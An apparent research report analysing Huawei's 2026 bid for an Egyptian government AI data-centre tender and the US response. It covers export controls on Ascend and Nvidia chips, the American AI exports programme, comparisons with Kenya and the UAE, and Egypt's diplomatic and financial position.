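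The State Department could therefore cite the programme, but could not have used it for the Egyptian bid in August. Its diplomats could still approach companies. Commerce had planned from the start to use ambassadors and foreign service officers to promote American AI exports, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The rules also let Commerce support companies outside the programme, so federal help was possible even though no package had been selected. One of the 78 applications may have named Egypt as a target market, but no published account connects any of them to the tender.

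Commerce had intended to decide on each application within 60 days of finding it complete, so even a complete proposal filed on the last day should have had an answer by about 20 September. The department announced its first selections on 16 November, roughly two months later. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) reported that Commerce chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft. By then the administration had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after "Super Intelligence", its term for AI.

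Selected consortia receive government support but no export contract. Some of their offers are far from what Egypt requested. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, describes a package led by the software company Salesforce and built around its own cloud, data management tools and AI agents. A ministry might find these useful, but they would not meet a tender for a data centre. Stan also reported that applications for the on-demand route would open on 30 November, more than three months after Huawei's bid became public. By early December, no sale appears to have been credited to the programme.

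Two months before the Egyptian case, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had argued that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft. They feared that it would merely approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Egypt illustrates the difference, because the order was small, the customer was short of dollars, and American infrastructure companies had never shown much interest in the country. If Washington wanted a bid for political reasons, it would probably have to offer the companies something in return.

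In November the Commerce Department (2026) announced an agreement with Qatar that would allow exports of advanced American semiconductors worth tens of billions of dollars. That is more than a thousand times the estimated cost of the Nvidia chips needed to match Huawei's offer to Egypt. The administration could evidently make large agreements with rich governments, but the Qatar agreement is weak evidence that it could organise a small sale to a government that lacked the money.

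### The Kenyan project

American companies have struggled to deliver a larger project elsewhere in Africa. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company backed by the state of Abu Dhabi, announced plans to invest more than $1 billion in Kenya. G42 and its partners were to build a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria to support a new East African region for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026) called the plan a case study in how power supply, policy direction and public interest can hold up large projects.

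Accounts differ on whether the Kenyan project failed or only stalled. theCUBE Research says it failed in May 2026 for lack of power infrastructure. In August, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described a flagship Kenyan project as suspended, and blamed the gap between plans for very large data centres and what African grids can supply. In September, Whitehead's *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (2026) called the project Microsoft's most stalled in Africa. Nganga, whose background is in government relations and public policy, took it over with her new job. Microsoft had apparently not given up on Kenya, so "stalled" is a safer description than "failed".

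Another developer, the Greek company Amaco Energy Group, proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would not use the national grid. Whitehead (2026), in *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*, presented this as a way around the constraint that had stalled Olkaria. The problem also occurs outside Africa. Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, reported that Microsoft left an AI data-centre project in Britain in October because of delays in getting electricity.

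theCUBE Research uses Kenya as a warning to Egypt, which had rolling blackouts in 2023 and 2024 as its gas supplies declined. It advises Cairo to demand a written plan that says who will provide the power. This is sensible advice for any data centre, but the comparison between the two projects is weak. A few hundred Nvidia chips would probably draw less than a megawatt, even with cooling, which is a far easier load to supply than a billion-dollar data centre. Huawei's larger number of chips would need more electricity for the same computing speed, so on power the American side would have had an advantage.

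Kenya's experience is better evidence of whether announced projects get built. Microsoft and G42 announced a project there with a price and a site, and two years later Kenya was still waiting for it. Egyptian officials had reason to doubt an American plan that had neither a price nor a site. They also had little evidence that Huawei could deliver, because it had never publicly confirmed exporting Ascend chips. But Huawei had already built and run a cloud region in Cairo, while the American consortium had not yet formed.

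### Would an American supplier limit surveillance?

Huawei and iFlytek offered to identify people by checking camera images against a national population database. theCUBE Research objects that neither side would restrict this, and that the American bid "simply proposes a different supplier". The objection is fair insofar as no American official is reported to have promised any limits, but the analyst could not have known the terms of a bid that nobody had seen. Bloomberg reported only that it was unclear whether Washington would limit how Egypt used the technology.

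American chips would not make such a system harder to build. Nvidia's accelerators can run face recognition at least as well as Huawei's, and the choice of chip does not affect whose faces are in the database. The software and the people who install it might change, because under the exports programme's rules a consortium could not include iFlytek, even as a subcontractor. Egypt would have to use another company's recognition software, or buy iFlytek's separately and get it to run on American hardware.

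The supplier's engineers can matter as much as its products. theCUBE Research cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia intercept encrypted communications and track political opponents. The newspaper found no evidence that Beijing or Huawei's leadership was directly involved. An American company might refuse such requests, or fear the publicity if it agreed. However, this would restrain only the company's staff, and Egyptian officials could still use a finished system as they liked.

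The exports programme's published criteria do not include a test of the effect on human rights. Commerce considers the end use and end user when it reviews a package, but treats them as national security matters, alongside export controls and cybersecurity. A pre-set consortium may not know its customers when it applies, and the listed possible uses include defence, law and government administration. Applicants must describe their privacy and security measures. These can protect records from hackers and foreign states, but would do much less to protect Egyptians from their own government, which would lawfully own the system.

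Egypt's data protection law was due to take full effect around November 2026, but its third article exempts national security bodies, according to theCUBE Research. Much of the work described in Huawei's bid could therefore fall outside the law, whichever company won.

The published accounts include no American reply to this objection. The closest is the State Department's statement that it would work with countries in ways that respect their sovereignty. Taken literally, that leaves decisions about surveillance to the Egyptian government.

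Washington could have argued more convincingly that if the US stayed out, Egypt could still buy the surveillance system from Huawei and iFlytek, and American officials would have no say in its design. If an American company supplied the chips, Washington could at least attach conditions to the export licence. This argument holds only if the licence restricts surveillance and someone checks that Egypt complies, and officials had publicly offered neither.

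## US export rules on Huawei's and Nvidia's chips

American export law affected bids using either American or Huawei chips. Nvidia and AMD needed the US government's permission to ship their best chips to Egypt. Since May 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also warned that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend chips, even abroad, might be breaking American law. BIS writes and enforces the controls on most commercial exports.

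### The May 2025 warning

US export rules can apply to a chip that never enters the United States. If a Chinese company designs a chip with certain American software, or a factory makes it on machines based on American technology, the chip may count as a "direct product" of that technology. Transferring it between companies may then require a US licence. The rule reaches very far because chip makers around the world have relied on such software and machines.

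BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), dated 13 May, applies this rule to advanced AI chips from Chinese designers. BIS saw a "high probability" that the companies involved had needed licences. It thought the designer had probably needed one to send its design files to the factory, and the factory another to send back the finished chips. A deal could also need a licence if it involved a company with certain designations on the Entity List, and Huawei has one of them. If the companies had not obtained licences, BIS reasoned, they had probably broken the rules in designing or making the chips.

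This matters to a foreign buyer because General Prohibition 10 forbids people to deal in an item they know was made or moved in breach of export controls. It covers ordering, buying, financing, transporting, storing, using and servicing the item, among other things. In a project like Egypt's, it could apply to the ministry that orders the chips, the bank that lends the money, the company that runs the data centre and the engineers who maintain the servers.

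The BIS guidance makes it easier to prove knowledge, which would normally be difficult. US export rules treat people as knowing something if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, and BIS used the same phrase about the licence requirements. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) described the guidance as notice to people and companies in the US and abroad. A large buyer with lawyers would therefore struggle to claim ignorance.

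BIS presumed that the prohibition applied to three named chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and said the list was not exhaustive. The law firm Freshfields noted that the guidance covers any Chinese chip that meets the technical definition of a controlled AI chip. Penalties can include fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges, which would cut a company off from American goods and technology.

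BIS advised buyers to ask their supplier to confirm that the US had authorised both the transfer of the design to the factory and the return of the chips. It also promised not to pursue anyone who obtained a chip solely to test its capabilities, but that exemption would not cover a government that wanted 2,008 chips for daily use.

In its original press release on the guidance, BIS stated that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within about a week, BIS had removed those words. The revised release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), describes the guidance as "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips. BIS kept the guidance itself in place, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025).

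The revised wording is closer to the legal argument. The original wording described every use of an Ascend chip as a violation, but the guidance relies on a presumption about how Huawei obtained the chips and on what the user knows.

### Is the Ascend 950 a controlled chip?

BIS issued its guidance before Huawei announced the 950 series, so it could not have named the main chip in the Egyptian bid. Whether the guidance covers the 950 depends on the chip's total processing performance. This score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many calculations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score.

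BIS's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, set the main threshold for data-centre chips at a score of 4,800. The score is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the arithmetic. Huawei says the 950DT runs at 1 petaflop (1,000 trillion operations per second) in 8-bit arithmetic and 2 petaflops in 4-bit. Both speeds give a score of 8,000, about two-thirds above the threshold.

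The same calculation for the other chips in this case, using the speeds given earlier, gives the following scores:

| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Bits | Score | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 390 (estimate) | 16 | about 6,200 | 1.3 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 1.7 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 11.3 |

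The result for the 950DT doesn't depend on Huawei's figures being exact. Even if the chip's peak speed were a third lower than promised, it would score about 5,300. Huawei's weaker software doesn't affect the score, which measures peak speed rather than the speed users get in practice. Memory doesn't affect it either, so the 950PR, which uses the same die, should score about the same.

Egypt could avoid buying any chip that BIS had named by choosing 950s for both the inference clusters and the training cloud. If it chose the older 910B for the inference clusters, 600 of its 2,008 chips would be a named model. Either way, every chip in the order would fit the definition.

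The delivery may also have needed American approval. Egypt is among the countries for which controlled AI chips require a US licence. If a 950DT is a direct product of American technology, Huawei would seem to need a licence to send it from China to Egypt, just as Nvidia needs one to send a B300. Nvidia will apply for the licence, but China rejects the American claim to control Huawei's chips.

### How strong is the case against a buyer?

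The guidance only widened BIS's interpretation of existing controls, as the Indian news site Firstpost pointed out in May 2025. BIS doesn't need a new rule to bring a case, because General Prohibition 10 was already binding before the guidance. The guidance adds a presumption and a warning, and a buyer could still dispute the presumption.

In such a dispute, much would depend on how Huawei's suppliers made the chips. BIS wrote in its guidance that they had "likely" used American technology, but gave no evidence about individual batches. The presumption will also weaken if Chinese factories replace American software and machines with their own. Azzam, the technology specialist, told Alhurra that US restrictions could encourage China to develop alternatives faster and lead developing countries to buy whatever non-American systems were available, even slower ones.

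Enforcing the rules against a foreign government is a bigger problem for BIS. It does not appear to have penalised any government for using Ascend chips, and a ministry in Cairo would be hard to punish with American fines or prison sentences. Private companies are more exposed. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted that the restrictions apply to non-US as well as US persons, and they also cover finance. An Egyptian bank that needs access to dollars, or a contractor that uses American equipment elsewhere, might refuse to work on the project even if the ministry felt safe from penalties.

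The political consequences of choosing Huawei would probably matter more to Egypt's government than the legal ones. Egypt receives American military assistance and needs US licences to import advanced American chips. Washington could refuse or delay those licences without having to prove anything about how Huawei made the 950.

No published account shows that American officials raised the guidance with Cairo. Alhurra mentions the guidance as background to the bid but reports no warning to the Egyptian government. Landau's remarks in July about less trustworthy alternatives were a sales argument and did not refer to export law. Adeli cites a Modern Diplomacy article whose web address refers to a US warning over Huawei's offer, but only for its account of the planned military and surveillance uses. Officials may have raised the guidance privately, but they had a reason to avoid it, since a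 threat of penalties would have been hard to reconcile with their promise to respect other countries' sovereignty.

### China's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce objected to the guidance within a week. It argued that the softer press release did not change the measure's discriminatory nature, according to MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025). The Japan Times reported that China also accused the Trump administration of undermining recent trade talks in Geneva.

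On 21 May the ministry went further, calling the measures "unilateral bullying and protectionism" in a statement quoted by the South China Morning Post. It warned that any organisation or individual that implements the American restrictions, or helps to do so, could face consequences under Chinese law, as Wang (2025) reported in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* for the state-owned China Daily. The ministry cited the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, which Export Compliance Daily describes as giving Beijing broad discretion to punish companies for obeying foreign restrictions against China.

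A company with business in both countries could therefore face penalties from either. An Egyptian bank, for example, would risk American penalties if it financed the Huawei project, and Chinese penalties if it refused and gave the US guidance as its reason. In practice, it could refuse on other grounds, such as price or credit risk. A ministry has even more freedom, because it can cite Nvidia's software as its reason for choosing the company and never mention export law. The influence of the US guidance is therefore hard to measure, since buyers who took it seriously would have good reason not to say so.

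### Malaysia's reversal

The guidance faced an early test within a week, when Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced in a speech that the country would be the first to activate a class of Ascend-powered AI servers "at national scale". The plan was to deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, according to Bloomberg's account in Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*. DeepSeek would also make one of its models available.

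David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X: "As I've been warning, the full Chinese stack is here." A day after the Malaysian announcement, Teo's office told Bloomberg that it was retracting the remarks on Huawei. It gave no reason, and it was unclear whether the project would continue.

The timing suggests that American pressure had an effect, but the guidance was only part of that pressure. Malaysia also wanted American chips, so its officials had a great deal to lose by arguing with Washington over 3,000 Huawei units. Oracle and other US companies were planning large data centres in Malaysia that needed high-end Nvidia processors. The Trump administration suspected that traders were sending such processors through Malaysia to China, and was drafting new chip controls that could include the country.

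Malaysia was again considering Huawei's Ascend chips for a national AI project in September 2026. Its earlier retraction therefore shows that Washington could make a government back away from an announcement, but it is much weaker evidence that Washington could stop a purchase.

Egypt, by contrast, had no announcement to withdraw in August 2026, because it had not chosen a supplier and news of Huawei's bid came from leaked documents. It also had few American data-centre projects that Washington could threaten to delay. An offer of Nvidia chips would give Egypt something to lose, so the guidance would work better with the counteroffer than alone.

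### Why Nvidia needs a licence for Egypt

BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, partly because Chinese buyers could obtain the chips through them. The new rules took effect on 17 November 2023. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described them as closing loopholes in the 2022 rules.

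The 2023 rule relies on lists that BIS already used for other exports. Country Group D:1 covers national security concerns, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Egypt is in D:4, so a seller needs a licence to send it an advanced accelerator, even though the listing stems from old concerns about missiles rather than Egypt's AI plans.

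In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to replace this system with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners would have had unrestricted access, and Adeli writes that Egypt was never likely to be among them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule published that July, explains that BIS continued to enforce the licence requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those that also belonged to certain favoured groups. So when Bloomberg reported Huawei's bid in August, Nvidia still needed an export licence for Egypt, although it no longer needed one for many other countries.

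BIS also requires a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company operates. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that this requirement still applied after the Diffusion Rule ended. Sales of Nvidia's best chips to Huawei's cloud region in Cairo would therefore need a licence for two reasons, the region's location and its owner, and in practice Huawei could offer Egypt only its own chips.

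A rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for licences to sell certain AI chips to China. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers. The recipient must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The seller must show that the order will not take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

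Egypt's terms could be quite different. A limit based on American sales would be pointless for a few hundred chips. Controls on remote access are more likely, because users in other countries can get most of a chip's benefit that way. Washington could also ask who would have administrator rights, whether Huawei equipment would connect to the servers, and whether Egypt would let inspectors count the chips. These are guesses based on other cases.

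### The UAE's path to easier access

The UAE shows that satisfying Washington can benefit a country but can take years. Until July 2026 it was in group D:4, like Egypt, and its main AI company, G42, had used Huawei equipment. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, with security assurances to the US and UAE governments.

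In May 2025 the US and the UAE agreed a framework for cooperation on AI. The deals announced during President Trump's visit to the region that month still required licences for the shipments, as Free Malaysia Today noted. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi state-owned company Humain to receive advanced chips, according to Lee. This approval came almost two years after G42 publicly promised to remove Chinese hardware.

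On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from group D:4 to A:5, a preferred group that includes close American allies. UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces, can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and their UAE subsidiaries can too.

The UAE's change of group left some limits in place. BIS kept the licence requirement for everyone in the country who is not on its approved list. State-owned companies and government contractors do not qualify through their ties to the state. Approval does not override the rules on prohibited uses and users.

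G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on the list, but BIS set their approval to expire on 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must either become American companies by then or apply again. Becoming American is a demanding condition for businesses so close to a foreign government. The expiry date also lets Washington keep bargaining after it has allowed the chips in.

Egypt had less to offer the US than the UAE did. BIS justified the change partly by the UAE's military cooperation, its own export controls and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Egypt is an old security partner of the US, but it could not match the UAE's investment. Huawei equipment was also so deeply built into Egypt's telecoms networks that requiring one company to remove it would not have addressed the problem.

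However, the UAE case suggests that the military part of the Egyptian tender was not necessarily a barrier. BIS approved the UAE's armed forces by name, so it does not reject every military user in the Middle East. An Egyptian application would depend more on the safeguards and on relations between the US and Egyptian governments.

A licence for one small data centre would also need much less negotiation than a new status for a whole country. Washington could have offered Egypt a single licence in the autumn of 2026 without moving the country out of D:4. The Egyptian buyer mainly needed to know whether the licence would arrive in time to compete with Huawei's promise to finish in 12 months, and the State Department did not answer that publicly.

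### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, which applies immediately, and BIS is collecting comments on it until January 2027. The rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not for Egypt. BIS sees a high risk that buyers in those five countries will divert chips.

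An American company still needs a licence to send controlled AI chips to Egypt. The rule restores the earlier licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS had been enforcing these requirements anyway, so for Egypt the rule mostly puts existing practice into the regulations.

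US companies now face a stricter rule in Egypt than in the five countries that BIS added because of the risk of diversion. In those five, the new licence requirement does not apply to chips for companies with American headquarters or parents, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft could equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence. The exemption does not cover countries in group D:4, which includes Egypt, so Microsoft would need a licence for the same chips there. BIS has separately approved Microsoft for the UAE through the July rule's list of recipients.

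The rule's other main change applies worldwide, including in Egypt. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. BIS measures that power by adding up the scores of the chips involved, and the limit is 12 million. Nvidia's B300 scores 54,000, so about 222 of them would reach the limit. An American system that matched the speed of Huawei's offer would have about 300 B300s, so Chinese companies would have to use roughly three-quarters of it before the control applied.

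That is unlikely in a data centre for Egyptian ministries. A ministry that ran iFlytek's recognition software for its own purposes would probably not be providing computing power to iFlytek, though it might be if it let iFlytek train products there. The control matters more for large commercial data centres, whose owners may want Chinese customers. It also covers later changes of use, so an Egyptian operator could need a licence years after the chips arrived. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres that share work across several sites have to count those sites together.

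BIS also threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status under its export rules. Egypt already needs licences, but a lower status could make them harder to get.

The legal basis for the warning about Ascend chips is still in place. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS can therefore still argue that American law covers a Chinese-made chip that Huawei delivers to Cairo.

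## Cairo's first answer, from the report to Xi Jinping's visit

No Egyptian official appears to have commented publicly on the tender in the twelve days after Bloomberg's report, from 26 August to 7 September, even to confirm that it existed. Egypt's foreign ministry had not responded to Bloomberg. Alhurra reported that Egypt had not chosen a supplier by 31 August, and Thompson (2026) wrote on 8 September that it had yet to announce a decision.

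This silence is weak evidence of a preference. Officials rarely discuss bids while they are comparing them, and twelve days is a short time in a government purchase. Egyptian officials also had reason to be careful because the leaked documents described software for identifying people from a national population database, and because openly favouring Huawei would have weakened Egypt's bargaining position before the Americans had named a price.

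Egypt's leaders were nevertheless dealing with both China and the United States. President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi received Xi Jinping on 1 September, and the communications minister met a group of American data-centre developers at about the time Xi left.

### What Xi and Sisi agreed

Beijing announced Xi's visit on 26 August, the day of Bloomberg's report, as theCUBE Research noted. Adeli thought the visit put Xi's authority behind Huawei's bid. The timing was probably a coincidence, since Xi came to mark 70 years of diplomatic relations and governments usually spend weeks or months preparing a state visit. Hamzawy (2026), in *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi's Egypt Visit*, saw turmoil in the Middle East as the real motive for the closer partnership. Wars in the region had cost the Suez Canal more than 60% of its revenue and threatened China's energy supplies from the Gulf.

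On the first day of the visit, the two presidents published articles in Egypt's state-run newspapers. Xi called for more "pragmatic collaboration" and Sisi praised Chinese investment, according to Fortune (2026). They held talks on 2 September and issued a joint statement, which the Egyptian Presidency published in full as *Egypt-China Joint Communiqué on the Further Deepening of their Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026). None of its 21 paragraphs mentions Huawei, iFlytek or the tender.

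Several passages in the statement cover the same fields as Huawei's bid. The presidents encouraged companies from both countries to work together on AI and digital transformation. They also agreed to expand cooperation in cloud computing, data centres, semiconductors and cybersecurity, to train people and to exchange technology. They gave no sums or deadlines for this work and named no companies. China could cite the statement in support of almost any technology sale to Egypt, but Egypt could buy nothing from Huawei without contradicting it.

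The Chinese wording is no stronger than the Egyptian. Wallstreetcn's *中华人民共和国和阿拉伯埃及共和国关于进一步深化全面战略伙伴关系的联合声明* carries the technology and finance passages as released by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The two versions list almost the same technologies, except that the Chinese text has "digital economy" where the Egyptian one has "data-driven economy".

Two other parts of the statement relate indirectly to the bid. Egypt praised China's initiative to launch a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but did not promise to join. The two sides also agreed to cooperate more closely on law enforcement and security. This cooperation could include surveillance technology of the kind Huawei and iFlytek had offered, but the statement's paragraph on it deals with organised crime, extradition and counterterrorism.

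### An AI agreement without a supplier

The two sides signed five documents in front of the presidents. Business Today Egypt's *Egypt & China sign 5 agreements to expand strategic cooperation* (2026) lists their subjects:

- priorities for cooperation under Egypt's Vision 2030 plan and China's Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme
- economic and technical cooperation
- industrial and supply chains
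- information technology
- the Suez Canal Economic Zone

None of these is labelled as an AI agreement, but the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with President Abdel Fattah El-Sisi of Egypt* (2026) lists AI among the subjects of the documents signed at the ceremony. This is most likely a different description of the information technology agreement. Egypt's communications ministry made that agreement with China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, which does not sell chips or build data centres. The agreement might help a Chinese company win work in Egypt, but it would not award a tender.

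Officials signed more than 20 other documents during the visit. The National's *Egypt and China take united stance on Nile water, Palestine and Taiwan* (2026) lists the digital economy, finance, telecoms, media and technology transfer among their subjects. The published accounts describe these documents only by subject, so one of them could involve Huawei.

An award to Huawei was still probably not among them. A contract for the first publicly confirmed export of Ascend chips would have given Xi an obvious success to announce in Cairo, and neither government announced one. Egypt was probably still considering its options, although the two governments might have kept a contract quiet to avoid American pressure, having seen Malaysia withdraw its remarks about Huawei within a day in 2025.

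### The Heka Data meeting

Raafat Hindy, the communications minister, met a delegation from the company Heka Data and a consortium of American data-centre developers. Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre* reports that Heka Data's chairman, Ahmed El-Hefny, led the delegation. Senior officials from the telecoms regulator, the technology agency ITIDA and the state-owned operator Telecom Egypt also attended.

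The visitors proposed a large integrated data centre and AI hub that would use Egypt's submarine cables and fibre-optic network. Shorouk News' headline, *وزير الاتصالات يبحث مع هيكا داتا والتحالف الأمريكي إقامة منطقة لمراكز البيانات* (2026), describes a whole zone for data centres and AI. The two sides were still discussing an idea, and the reports do not mention a contract.

The meeting most likely took place on Thursday 3 September. Xinhua's *Xi leaves Egypt after state visit* (2026) reports that Xi left on Wednesday 2 September, and Shorouk News had published its story by early the next afternoon. Lee, citing Egyptian state media, places the meeting after Xi left. But if the ministry waited a day before publicising it, Hindy could have met the Americans while Xi was still in Cairo. Either way, his ministry was discussing an American-backed project within about a day of its agreement with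 China.

There is no evidence that this consortium was part of the State Department's effort. Telecompaper does not describe any role for the department in the meeting. Lee mentions Huawei's bid, an American "rival offer" and the meeting close together, so a reader might think the developers made the rival offer, but Lee does not say they did.

The companies were also developers, whereas the State Department had approached two chip designers and a cloud company. Developers typically find land, power and finance for a data centre and then rent out the space, so they could have worked with Nvidia or Microsoft but not replaced them. This group did not sign the Nvidia-based deal that Egypt celebrated on 8 September. The partners in that deal were Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric, according to Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt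 AI data centre*.

The project also differed from the tender, in which the government had asked for data centres for its own services and would be the buyer. A hub built around international cables would need to attract paying customers, some of them abroad. Egypt could accept the hub and still buy Huawei's chips for its ministries.

American diplomats may have encouraged the developers indirectly. Heka Data's proposal looks much like the projects that Steven Haines of the Commerce Department asked Egyptian companies to suggest at the Cairo forum in July. That would make it part of the general American sales campaign, which began before Huawei's bid became public.

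### Dollars, yuan and debt

Egypt's finances gave Chinese suppliers an advantage, although they did not rule out an American purchase. According to theCUBE Research, Egypt planned to invest $500 million to $860 million a year in its technology strategy from the 2026–27 financial year. Adeli describes discussions about spending several hundred million dollars a year on data centres and cloud services until 2030. Huawei's 2,008 chips would cost an estimated $40 million, or 5% to 8% of one year's planned investment. Buildings and software would cost extra.

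The currency may have mattered more than the total. Egypt needs dollars to pay its foreign debt and buy many of its imports, and China offered ways to spend fewer of them. Under the two countries' currency swap, Egypt's central bank exchanges pounds for yuan with China's. The banks later reverse the exchange, and the one that drew on the swap pays interest. In the joint statement, the presidents welcomed the swap's renewal and enlargement.

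They also praised Egypt's use of panda bonds, which are yuan bonds that foreign borrowers sell to investors in China, and encouraged banks in both countries to support digital projects. Hamzawy thinks more trade in local currencies will help Egypt rely less on the dollar.

However, Egypt has to repay borrowed yuan, and it earns few because it buys much more from China than it sells there. The presidents promised to seek more balanced trade and bring more Egyptian goods into China, but if Egypt paid Huawei with money from the swap, it might still have to use dollars later to buy the yuan it owed. The swap would give a government short of cash more time to pay, but would not make the system cheaper.

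Chinese loans for larger projects can also influence a small tender. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard University, judged in June that Egypt's government bases its legitimacy on expensive megaprojects and increasingly relies on outside money to pay for them. Rejecting Huawei would not necessarily upset Chinese lenders, but officials who hoped for Chinese money for a railway or an industrial zone would have had a reason to avoid doing so publicly during Xi's visit.

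Washington also had some financial influence over Egypt, whose International Monetary Fund programme was due to end in December. The US is the fund's largest shareholder, so its support would matter if Egypt wanted another loan. There is no sign in the published accounts that American officials raised this in connection with the tender.

### Electricity and military ties

Despite Egypt's recent blackouts, electricity probably had little effect on the choice between the two bids, because both systems would be small enough to run on backup generators during a power cut. By contrast, the hub that Heka Data proposed would need a firm promise of supply before its developers could raise money, because large commercial data centres can draw tens or hundreds of megawatts.

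Military ties gave Egypt a stronger reason not to offend the US. Hamzawy describes the US as a hugely important military and diplomatic partner for Egypt, including on Gaza, Libya and Sudan. Egypt's air force flies Western-made fighters and relies on the countries that supplied them for spare parts, weapons and technical support, which China could not easily replace.

Even so, Egypt was already testing how far it could work with the Chinese military. A few days before Xi arrived, Egyptian pilots flew their Western-made fighters alongside Chinese ones in the second Eagles of Civilization exercise. The Media Line's *As US-Egypt Relations Strain, China Expands Influence in Cairo* describes Egypt as keeping its American military partnership while developing defence ties with China. If Washington tolerated joint air exercises, Egyptian officials might reasonably have expected it to tolerate a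 small data centre.

Huawei's bid includes military use, which makes that less certain. A data centre could hold military records for years, with Huawei's engineers maintaining the servers, whereas an exercise ends after a few days. American officers might share less information with Egyptian forces as a result. They might object much less to a Huawei system that handled only traffic or farming data, so the Egyptian government could have reduced the diplomatic risk by separating the military work from the rest.

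### The case for dealing with both

Egypt has worked with several powers at once for years. The Belfer Center calls this "strategic partnership without strategic alignment", with Egypt prioritising its relationship with Washington while building defence, energy and technology ties with China, Russia and European countries. Hamzawy contrasts this with the 1950s and 1960s, when Egypt was the Soviet Union's main ally in the Middle East, and argues that Egypt now does not want to bind itself to any patron.

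China endorsed this policy in the joint statement, praising Egypt's "principle of strategic balance". That made it hard for Beijing to treat an Egyptian purchase from Nvidia as a betrayal. The policy was more awkward for the US, because American officials were presenting the choice of AI infrastructure as a choice of strategic partner.

Having two bidders might also get Egypt better terms on price, financing and technology transfer, according to a blog post by the Serrari Group. Technology transfer may be the most valuable of these, because Huawei's earlier training programmes had left Egyptians better able to run its equipment than to build their own. At this point, though, one side had made a detailed proposal and the other had only expressed interest.

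Some writers think China's terms are better. Asia Global Institute's *Why Egypt is welcoming China with open arms instead of the US* (2025) summarises an article in which Sebastian Contin Trillo-Figueroa and Mohamed Ibrahim Hafez argue that Beijing provides money and engineering without conditions. After the visit, *The US wants the world to pick a side on AI* (2026), a CNN analysis carried by Egypt Independent, suggested that many countries might find China's AI offer more compelling than the American one.

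The phrase "without conditions" is too generous to China. In the joint statement Egypt supported China's position on Taiwan, including "national reunification", and China recognised Egypt's right to protect its water supply from the Nile. Egypt's support on Taiwan was not new, and the statement does not tie it to any loan or sale, but China evidently expects political support from its partners. Egypt can easily meet China's requests, whereas an American export licence could restrict who works in an Egyptian government building.

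Egypt could also have split the work between suppliers. Huawei's proposal already separated a training cloud from two inference clusters, so in principle one supplier could have provided the cloud and another the clusters. This would have given Egypt some protection if Washington withdrew a licence or Huawei ran short of chips.

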